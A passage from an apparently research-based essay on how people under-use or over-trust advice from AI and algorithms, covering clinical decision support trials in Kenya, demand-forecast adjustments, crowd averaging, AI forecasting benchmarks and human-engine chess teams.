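Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, ran into both problems in turn. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and diagnose and prescribe independently. In 2024, they could press a button during a visit to get advice from a language model. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians requested advice in 47% of 78,366 consultations over three months.

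In 2025, Penda introduced a version that checked every visit automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though she could leave her decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the introduction of this version. Half of the clinicians saw the AI's signals, while for the other half it ran silently. The researchers tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the AI's last check of some part of the visit was still red. At first, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so showing clinicians the signals was making little difference. Later, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the signals and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

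Penda had changed several things in the meantime. The AI had been responding slowly, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Managers told clinicians how their rate compared with their colleagues'. At each clinic, a respected colleague explained how to use the tool well, and clinicians received weekly coaching. Staff had also adjusted which problems triggered a red alert, because early versions raised too many alerts about missing details in the patient's history.

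Because these changes overlapped, we can't tell how much of the original problem was clinicians not believing the AI. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the AI issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them.

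The benefit to care also grew. In the first month, clinicians with the alerts made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without, a difference that could have been due to chance. After that, they made 13% fewer. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

Independent doctors found treatment errors in 68% of the visits in which the treatment signal stayed red, compared with 34% of those in which it ended green. The red signal was informative, but leaving it red wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the doctors found no significant treatment error in about a third of those visits.

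*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, the clinicians had followed some or all of the advice, so counting only outright rejections would miss most of the unjustified responses.

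The trial didn't show that access to the advice helped patients recover. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After statistical adjustment, the difference favoured the AI but could still have been due to chance. Failures were rare, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Judging by their notes, clinicians with the AI did produce better diagnoses and treatment plans.

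### Opacity and legal liability

A doctor who can't see how an AI reached its answer can't easily check it. In the ear-disease study, the AI gave a diagnosis without a confidence level or any indication of which part of the image it was based on. Roser and colleagues recommend AI that explains its answers, but neither study tested whether an explanation would have prevented rejections.

Chanda and colleagues provide better evidence, because their doctors recorded whether they thought any of CORA's citations supported its answer.

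| | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Gave up a correct first answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No citation seemed to support the answer | 34% | 8% |
| At least one citation seemed to support it | 77% | 65% |

When doctors thought they saw supporting evidence, they accepted far more correct advice, but also far more wrong advice. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′) was about 1.0 without apparent support and 0.3 with it. Paying attention to citations made sense, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most doctors saw support and 66% of the others. But doctors seem to have become too uncritical of the advice once they found a supportive citation.

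This comparison can't show that opacity causes under-reliance, because the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random. A doctor who already finds an answer convincing may be more inclined to judge that its sources support it.

Legal liability could also make doctors reject good advice. Suppose that wrongly following an AI and wrongly ignoring it would do a patient equal harm. The patient is then better off if the doctor follows any advice that is more than 50% likely to be right. But if the doctor expects three times as much blame for harm from following the AI, she minimizes her expected blame by following only advice that is more than 75% likely to be right. She would then reject advice with a 70% chance of being right, even though following it would be better for the patient.

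The evidence for this is thin. *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulated environment for testing how psychologists work with AI, states that reputational risk and unclear professional norms often lead clinicians to resist correct recommendations. This claim is background cited from earlier work, and it concerns reputation more than lawsuits. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how AI spreads accountability across developers, hospitals and users, whereas one identifiable clinician is responsible for an unassisted decision.

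Liability could equally push doctors to accept more advice. If a patient dies after a doctor dismissed a red alert, the hospital's records may show the dismissal, and a lawyer will ask why. Whether doctors are more afraid of being sued for following the AI or for overruling it probably depends on whether following it has become normal practice in their specialty.

### When doctors follow wrong advice

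Doctors also accept bad advice. In a 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave practising doctors chest X-rays with accurate or inaccurate advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) reports that doctors at all levels of expertise were susceptible to inaccurate advice, but that the experiment doesn't establish an effect specific to AI in every setting. The experiment also doesn't show that doctors abandoned opinions measured before they saw the advice.

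Training in AI doesn't necessarily protect doctors from following wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with access to ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those.

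The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Because half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, over-reliance was also much more harmful than it would be with a good system.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors who see how patients fare notice that an AI is wrong. In their first experiment, 105 doctors decided whether to give an imaginary drug to each of 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

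The doctors learned after every decision whether the patient had recovered, but they kept trusting the labels. They treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, the drug didn't work, and the doctors failed to realise that as well.

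The doctors' decisions made the labels look right. With those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 48% of the others, because more of the first group received the drug. To detect the error, a doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. No single patient's outcome showed that the label was wrong, whereas a forecast that misses the true figure is an obvious error. This difference may help explain why these doctors kept trusting the AI when Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost trust in theirs.

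### Which error dominates

The answer depends heavily on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the doctor. Three of the studies allow a comparison. This table covers only cases in which the AI contradicted the doctor's first answer:

| | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ear disease | 55–71 of 434–450 (13–16%) | 16 of 49–65 (25–33%) |
| Barrett's oesophagus | 154 of 240 (64%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
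| Dermatology questions | 61 of 171 (36%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

In the dermatology study, doctors were about as likely to reject a given piece of correct advice as to accept a given piece of wrong advice. But the AI was right in 78% of these disagreements, so they rejected correct advice 61 times and accepted wrong advice 17 times. The ear doctors were more likely to accept a given piece of wrong advice than to reject a given piece of correct advice, but they still rejected correct advice at least three times as often in total. In all three studies, the doctors would have got more of these cases right by always adopting the AI's answer.

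Accepting wrong advice can easily become more common than rejecting correct advice when half of the recommendations contain errors, as in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The same can happen when a hospital installs a poor system, or uses a good one on patients unlike those it was trained on. Counting these mistakes also doesn't measure the harm they cause.

Doctors may also accept advice more easily before they have committed to a decision. In the ear and dermatology studies, doctors gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so accepting the advice meant admitting a mistake. In Vinas and colleagues' experiments, doctors saw the label from the start and had no other information about the patient. Penda tested alerts that appeared as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take back.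 But these studies differ in many other ways, so they can't show how much of the difference in acceptance is due to timing.

The same group of clinicians can often make both errors, rejecting good advice and following bad advice. When experts reviewed 1,469 consultations from Penda's earlier, push-button system, they found that the AI's advice nearly always followed local guidelines, but clinicians changed nothing in response to it in 62% of cases. Some of their notes needed no change, but where the notes contained a risk to the patient, the advice led clinicians to remove or reduce it only about a fifth of the time. Clinicians also appeared to adopt potentially harmful advice, fully or partly, in 67 of the 115 responses that contained it. Persuading them to trust the AI more might have led them to act on more of the good advice, but it would probably also have led them to adopt more of the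 harmful advice.

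## Forecasting: adjusting models and discounting the crowd

Forecasters mostly receive advice as a number, so they can lose some of its value without rejecting it outright, whereas a doctor usually has to accept or reject a diagnosis. A planner who changes an accurate sales forecast by 10% makes it less accurate. An analyst who sees the average of fifty other people's forecasts and barely moves their own towards it loses most of the benefit of what those people knew.

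### Adjusting a sales forecast

Companies with thousands of products use software to predict demand for each one, usually by extrapolating past sales. Planners then review the predictions and change some of them. They may have a good reason, such as a promotion next month that the sales history doesn't reflect.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies to find out whether planners' changes to model forecasts help (*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, 2009). *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the companies, all based in Britain: a drug maker, a food maker, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. Planners at the food company changed 91% of the forecasts. The retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8%, but they had more than 26,000 to get through every week.

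At the three manufacturers, the changes helped a little. They cut the average error, measured as a percentage of actual sales, by 3.6 percentage points. But the direction of the change mattered a great deal, as these figures from an earlier version of the research, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, show:

| | Forecasts that planners raised | Forecasts that planners lowered |
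|---|---|---|
| Number | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Average error before and after | 29% → 40% | 47% → 27% |
| Median error before and after | 20% → 18% | 21% → 16% |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 34% | 28% |

When planners raised a forecast, it typically became slightly more accurate, but some became so much worse that the average error rose by more than ten percentage points. Planners were generally right that these forecasts were too low. The median one went from about 10% below actual sales to 9% above, so they raised it roughly twice as far as they should have. When they lowered forecasts, the median went from 14% too high to 2% too low. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the excessive increases to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing don't discourage.

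They also calculate that if planners had only been able to lower forecasts, their changes would have cut the average error by over 20 points instead of 3.6. The two figures don't seem comparable, because the 20 points is the gain on only the forecasts that planners lowered, while the 3.6 is averaged over all the forecasts they changed. Averaged the same way, the 20 points becomes about 9, which is still a large improvement from forbidding more than half of the planners' changes.

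Accuracy also depended on the size of the change. Larger changes tended to improve it, while small ones often reduced it. At the manufacturers, planners who raised a forecast by a relatively small amount got the direction right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 74% for large increases. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that planners make a large change only when they have information to support it, because senior managers will ask questions if it fails. Many small changes seemed to be made more to show that the planner was still doing her job. One consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, before everyone gets tired.

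Planners also find reasons for random movements in sales. Fildes and Goodwin borrow an example from Nassim Taleb. After the capture of Saddam Hussein in December 2003, Bloomberg News attributed a rise in the price of US government bonds to the capture, and half an hour later attributed a fall to it as well. A statistical forecast comes without a story, so planners tend to favor a story over the forecast. Feedback doesn't necessarily stop people from making harmful adjustments. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept adjusting forecasts while a display showed them that their adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

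When the retailer's forecasters raised a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. But they often weren't predicting sales. They were estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and called the result a forecast. It would therefore be a mistake to count these overrides as rejections of correct advice. The software's advice also wasn't very good. Repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software or the forecasters.

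In a more recent study, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Raising forecasts was again riskier than lowering them. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, which is the main justification for letting them adjust forecasts.

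### Merchants who overruled a stocking tool

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, directly measured what forecast errors cost an American retailer of car parts. The retailer's tool predicted demand for each part in each store, using data such as local car registrations and weather, and flagged products that didn't earn enough to justify their shelf space. The merchants, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations and kept those products.

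*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) describes the 12-month trial, which covered more than 30,000 products. The retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, which it picked at random. Overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

For new products whose sales were still growing, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because the vast majority of parts were for established or declining products. New parts have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but the merchants also got information from manufacturers, whom they talked to all the time. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets it repaired at a dealership, which buys parts directly from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer knows early which parts are failing.

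Merchants know whether a part is new before they override the tool, so overriding was a good policy for new parts but a bad one for old parts. The merchants' errors also resemble the planners', because raising sales forecasts and refusing to drop slow products both lead to too much stock.

In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, described in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. Profit was 4.92% higher than with no human involvement.

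The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues sets out when such a change should help. Call the algorithm's error e and the merchant's adjustment a. The variance of the error after the adjustment is:

var(e + a) = var(e) + var(a) + 2 cov(e, a)

An adjustment unrelated to the algorithm's error has zero covariance with it, so it only adds noise. Adjustments reduce the variance of the forecast error only if this covariance is below −var(a)/2, where var(a) is the variance of the adjustments. A merchant with real private information can therefore still make the forecast worse, if her adjustments add more variance than her information removes. In the experiment, the adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the error of −2,065, so they added 2,361 to the variance and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,769.

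The gain varied widely across products. Letting merchants adjust the forecast cut the squared error by about 60% for the 521 new products but made almost no difference for the other 16,955. Profit rose significantly only on the 30% of products that had earned the most the year before, and it fell on some of the less lucrative ones. Among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of the low earners and 82% of the high earners. They made somewhat larger changes to the high earners, but they seem to have been barely selective about which forecasts to change.

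The two experiments' results may differ because merchants in the later one changed only an input and left the stocking decision to the algorithm, but the tools and products also differed.

### Why an average beats most of its members

Forecasters also make too little use of each other's advice. Suppose five people predict how many visitors a museum will have next week, and 1,000 turn up.

| | Forecast | Error if 1,000 come | Error if 800 come |
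|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 820 | 180 | 20 |
| Ben | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Chloe | 990 | 10 | 190 |
| Dev | 1,130 | 130 | 330 |
| Ella | 1,260 | 260 | 460 |
| Average of the five | 1,020 | 20 | 220 |

With 1,000 visitors, the average beats everyone except Chloe, and nobody could have known beforehand to trust her. The average does well because some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancel.

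Now suppose a train strike that nobody foresaw keeps 200 people away. All five forecasts are too high, so their errors don't cancel and the average is off by 220. That is the mean of the five individual errors, so the crowd is no better than its typical member. In real crowds, errors partly cancel. If each person's typical error is 10 and the errors are unrelated, the average of ten people has a typical error of 3.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is 6.1, and adding more people can't bring it below 5.5.

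Someone who is as accurate as the other people in a crowd should count her own estimate the same as each of theirs. *Utility and use of accuracy cues in social learning of crowd preferences* gives the usual rule that the average of n other estimates should get a weight of n/(n + 1), which is 50% for one other person, 75% for three and 91% for ten. The rule still holds when errors are partly shared, provided that everyone's errors overlap to the same degree.

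### Discounting the crowd

In *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, Mannes (2009) reports four studies in which people rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones but didn't fully act on that belief. They gave a group's advice more weight than one person's, but the size of the group made only a modest difference. Most stuck to their own first estimates and were less accurate as a result.

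A conference poster by Fernandez Duque (2019) reports that people gave advice a weight of 0.35 when it came from one adviser and 0.43 when it was the average of three. The ideal weights for equally accurate people would be 0.5 and 0.75. Suppose everyone's typical error is 10 and the errors are unrelated. Someone who gives the average of three advisers a weight of 0.43 would have a typical error of 6.2, compared with 5 at the ideal weight and 5.8 if she ignored her own opinion and copied the average. People who understood the relevant statistics better were no more sensitive to the number of advisers, which suggests that a training course might not fix this.

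In *The Cost of Collaboration*, by Minson and Mueller (2012), people made estimates alone or in pairs, then saw an estimate from another person or another pair. People working alone gave 32% weight to a single person's estimate and 33% to a pair's, while pairs gave them 19% and 20%. Both groups gave almost the same weight to one adviser as to two, but pairs gave less weight to advice overall, which Minson and Mueller attribute to the pairs' greater confidence in their own estimates.

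Minson and Mueller calculate that the pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had given outside estimates as much weight as individuals did. Giving an outsider less weight makes sense when two people have already pooled independent opinions, because the outsider's is then one of three opinions and deserves a weight of a third instead of a half. But these pairs discussed each question without first writing down separate answers, and their initial estimates were not significantly more accurate than those of people working alone. A committee that reviews AI advice could easily have the same problem.

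Much of the discounting seems to come from already having an opinion. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel compared people who had their own view of a question with people who combined others' estimates "blindfolded", without a view of their own. The blindfolded group weighted the estimates evenly and was more accurate in all three studies, but it was also less confident.

*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports that people moved substantially further towards other people's estimates when they saw only the average than when they saw each estimate. A list makes it easy to pick out the estimates that agree with your own. But in groups of 12, the people who saw the average didn't show the extra gain in individual accuracy that the researchers' model had predicted.

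The national-security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment made little use of an algorithm that averaged other people's forecasts, probably in part because they discounted the crowd's judgment.

### People who can see a machine's forecast

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether people and machines together could predict world events better than people alone. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entry, a system called SAGE. Over eight months, 1,085 people used it to forecast 398 questions. Some could see forecasts from statistical models, while others saw only historical data.

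Skilled forecasters did better with the machine forecasts than without them, so they didn't simply ignore the advice. The system also included machine forecasts directly in its overall average, which improved accuracy too and didn't require anyone to accept the advice.

Language models can discuss a question as well as give a numerical forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave each of 991 people one of three assistants. One was GPT-4 instructed to reason like a top forecaster. Another was GPT-4 instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often such events usually happen). The control group had an older model that didn't give numerical forecasts. People with either GPT-4 assistant were roughly a quarter more accurate than the control group.

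The deliberately bad forecaster helped almost as much, which makes the result harder to interpret. Perhaps people picked out its useful information and discounted the rest, or talking the question through helped regardless of the advice. The trial covered only six questions, and it doesn't show how much further people would have improved by copying the better assistant's numbers.

### Where AI forecasters stand

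The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Extrapolating the trend, it expected models to match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with an uncertainty range of late 2025 to early 2028.

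That date has now arrived, and a ranking from October 2025 can't show who is ahead today. GPT-4.5 is several generations old. It would be unwise to design a process on the assumption that expert humans still forecast better than the best AI, or to treat an extrapolated date as a measured result.

Even a clearly worse forecaster can improve a combined forecast. Halawi and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that was less accurate than the human crowd on a forecasting platform. Mixing its forecasts into the crowd's with a small weight gave slightly more accurate forecasts than the crowd's alone. Less accurate people should likewise be able to improve a more accurate AI's forecasts, as long as their errors differ enough from the AI's.

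When an AI's forecast and a person's are averaged with the best possible weights, the weaker forecaster improves the result as long as the correlation between their errors is below the stronger forecaster's typical error divided by the weaker one's. This follows from the formula for the variance of an average. If the AI's typical error is 10 and the person's is 15, the limit is 10/15, or 0.67. The limit falls as AI improves, so if the AI's typical error dropped to 5 and the person's stayed at 15, it would be 0.33. If the person reads the same news as the AI and draws the same conclusions from it, the correlation might well be higher than that.

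### Blending by judgement or by formula

We can use the same example to compare ways of combining the two forecasts. The AI's typical error is 10, the person's is 15, and neither is biased. In the last column, the person combines the forecasts herself and gives the AI's a weight of 37%, the average that Bailey and colleagues found for advisers of unstated quality.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Error with best weights | Error with a plain average | Error if the person blends |
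|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 8.3 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 9.3 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.2 |

In every row, the person's own blend is worse than the AI alone. A plain average does better than her blend, but it beats the AI only when their errors are unrelated. The best weights never do worse than the AI, but someone has to estimate them from past forecasts, and a bad estimate could easily lose more accuracy than the weighting gains. When there are few past forecasts and the person and the AI are about equally accurate, a plain average is hard to improve on.

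Language models can also be poor at combining their own forecasts with human ones. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own forecasts. Both models became more accurate, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

The strongest argument for letting people blend their own forecasts with the model's is that a fixed weight can't respond to news. If a supplier tells a merchant that a new part is failing everywhere, she should change the model's forecast a lot, and a formula that gives her forecast 23% of the weight will lose most of what she knows. But a formula can use different weights in different situations. The parts retailer could give merchants' forecasts a lot of weight for new products and little for old ones. A company whose planners raise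 forecasts twice as far as they should could apply half of each increase and all of each decrease. Fildes and colleagues improved accuracy with a correction of this general kind, which removed bias from forecasts after planners had adjusted them.

For a formula to work, the person should usually give her forecast before she sees the AI's. Otherwise her forecast already reflects part of the AI's evidence, and the formula counts that evidence twice. The planners in these studies instead started from the software's forecast and changed it, which leaves the company with no record of what they would have predicted on their own.

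## Chess: from useful human partners to overrides that cost points

The value of a human override depends on how good the machine is, and chess provides a long record of how that value changes as machines improve. People have teamed up with chess engines, programs that analyse positions and recommend moves, since 1998, when the best humans and the best machines were closely matched.

### Kasparov's match and the freestyle tournaments

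Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in what he called Advanced Chess, where each player could consult a computer during the game. The match ended 3–3, according to *The Rise and Fall*, a history of human-computer chess teams. A human playing with an engine later became known as a "centaur".

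Freestyle tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of them between 2005 and 2008. Steven Cramton, a school football coach, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, won the first. They were club players with US ratings of 1685 and about 1400, but they beat teams of strong grandmasters using three ordinary computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, had already gone out in the main tournament, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

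Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process outperformed both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) reprints the passage. One tournament is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, particularly as the winners came close to losing one of their matches.

### What the humans contributed

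Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or the engines' consensus. Then they divided up the analysis and compared the evaluations of different engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each engine evaluated different kinds of position. Engines of that period also missed consequences beyond their search depth, so the two men led them further down promising lines.

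They prepared their openings with equal care. In the decisive game, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they chose an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of engine games, and a move order that they expected would draw Dobrov into their preparation, which it did. By move 16, they had two minutes more on their clock than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes out of 60. They used the extra time later, on positions they hadn't prepared.

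In that game, they mostly decided what to ask the engines and which engine to believe. Only one of the decisions they describe was clearly an override. On move 23, they moved their queen to force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square, although nearly every engine preferred a quiet pawn move. They won, but they already thought Dobrov might be lost, so the win doesn't show that the queen move was better.

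### How much difference they made

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by unassisted engines from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched the move Stockfish rated best. Their errors were slightly larger on average than the engines' errors, but many of the engines with small errors had played with much more thinking time. The teams seem to have been roughly as good as the best engines of the time, and perhaps a little better. Some of their strength could have come from running several engines at once, which doesn't require much human judgement.

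Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017. In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, where people play with engines, a player's chess rating made almost no difference. Some people were still consistently better at centaur games than others, but this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to being good at ordinary chess.

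### When the contribution shrank

Under the chess rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75%. Around 2015, *The New Chess World Champion* put the top engine near 3300, almost 450 points above the best human. With that gap, the human should score about 7%, although engine and human ratings are only roughly comparable. The gap has since grown much larger. According to The Spectator's *Man and machine*, in 2025 an engine beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 at fast chess despite starting every game without one of its knights.

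These figures show how badly a human would do alone. A human could still be a useful partner, because a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one's forecasts if their errors differ enough. We need results from teams to know whether humans help.

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. Before engines became strong, the best players won often. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, as Jon Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Edwards won the 32nd championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022, with two wins and 14 draws.

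*32nd ICCF WC statistics* gives the results of that final, and the first three rows below come from Krakowski and colleagues:

| Games | Drawn |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tournaments | 39% |
| Centaur tournaments | 54% |
| Engine tournaments | 77% |
| Correspondence final, 2020–2022 | 88% |
| The same final, without one player who lost 13 games | 97% |

The samples differ in the strength of the players and the time they had, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of engines. But the few wins in the correspondence final are weak evidence of human ingenuity. The Spectator attributes one of Edwards's two wins to an opponent apparently entering a move incorrectly, and the other to a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. It counts only one ordinary win in the other 120 games. The next final looked similar. Blass (2024), in *Chess is a Draw*, quotes a forum post reporting that every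 game had been drawn except those of a player who had died.

The change is hard to date precisely. In *Draws are getting cheaper, are 15W enough?*, a freestyle chess player who posts as Ozymandias reports losing no games by 2012 and one in 2014. In a later event, the top 20 players drew more than 99% of their games. By the mid-2010s, human partners had probably stopped deciding many games between top teams. That estimate rests partly on players' recollections, and a proper test would have compared the same engine on the same hardware with and without a human partner.

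High draw rates are also ambiguous evidence about whether people still improve on engines' play. Engines playing without human help drew 53 of the 64 games in the final that *The New Chess World Champion* describes. If good play by both sides nearly always leads to a draw, a person could improve a team's moves slightly without ever winning a game. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* still credits players with valuable opening research, done with the engine. Finer scoring might show whether such work matters. A system discussed in ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) splits the points 3–1 instead of 2–2 in some draws where one side is ahead in material.

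### Adding nothing and losing points

Humans can add nothing to an engine without costing it points, as when a player copies every engine move. Even a player who knows something the engine doesn't can lose points by overriding it.

Suppose a player disagrees with her engine ten times in a game. Nine of her moves would each lower her expected score by 0.03 points, where a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5. The tenth would raise it by 0.05. If she overrides the engine all ten times, she loses 0.22 points. If she could pick out the tenth move and override the engine only there, she would gain 0.05. Her problem is telling good overrides from bad ones, which gets harder as the engine improves because good overrides become rarer.

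Edwards may have found one of the good overrides. In a post quoted in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, he describes spending 38 moves forcing an opponent to advance a pawn one square. He says no computer would find the sequence, but the game still ended in a draw.

The correspondence results mostly show whether humans add anything. They are much weaker evidence of how much harm overrides do, because players can check their ideas with an engine first and so rarely play a bad override. One poster in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) believes that all the finalists check their ideas this way. The same discussion identifies a losing move in one correspondence game where Stockfish had suggested a different move, but an old engine recommended the losing move, so the player may simply have trusted that engine.

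The argument that overrides now lose points therefore rests mainly on the difference in strength. If an engine is hundreds of rating points stronger than the human, its move will usually be at least as good when they disagree, and someone who can't recognise the exceptions should follow it. The inference is strong, but nobody seems to have measured the loss directly in centaur games.

There is better evidence that chess players waste good advice, although the advice came from humans. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When expert advice fails to reduce the productivity gap*, asked tournament players in Lebanon to estimate how far ahead one side was in positions from past games. The players could then revise their estimates after seeing an adviser's answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, reports that players stuck to their first estimates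 so often that they missed a large share of the potential gain from the advice. Weaker players lost the most. People often favor their own answers, and these players did so even though they knew from their ratings roughly how good they were.

### Showing the move, or only saying that it matters

An engine can also help without recommending a move. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this in *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025), in which about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

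Showing players the best move and warning them without giving a move both worked better than no help. Seeing the best move improved the immediate decision more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. One participant, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, admitted to getting lazy and trusting the recommended moves without calculating. A warning alone helped less at the time but led to stronger play afterwards.

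For expert players, the warning gave over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move. This is relevant to under-reliance because a player who gets only a warning has no recommended move to reject. Once warned, experts could apparently find much of the answer themselves. Weaker players gained less from warnings and often needed to see the move. The approach also requires a machine that can tell which moments are critical. A chess engine can do this, but an AI in other fields may not be able to.

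The researchers don't report how often players declined the best move when they saw it, so we can't tell how much correct advice the players rejected. But their account does suggest a good reason to decline some of it. An engine chooses its best move on the assumption that an engine will play the next ones too. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) instead proposes *value-aware* advice, which takes account of how the particular human is likely to continue. A sacrifice that wins only if five precise moves follow is poor advice for a beginner who has to find those moves alone. If she plays something simpler, she may improve her chances, even though an engine would mark her move as a mistake.

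### Honest advice among liars

Players can at least assume that their own engine is designed to help them win. *Deception Chess*, an experiment on the discussion forum LessWrong, removed that assumption. A weak player called Alex got advice from three stronger players while playing against a chess program. One was honest and the other two wanted Alex to lose, but Alex didn't know which was which.

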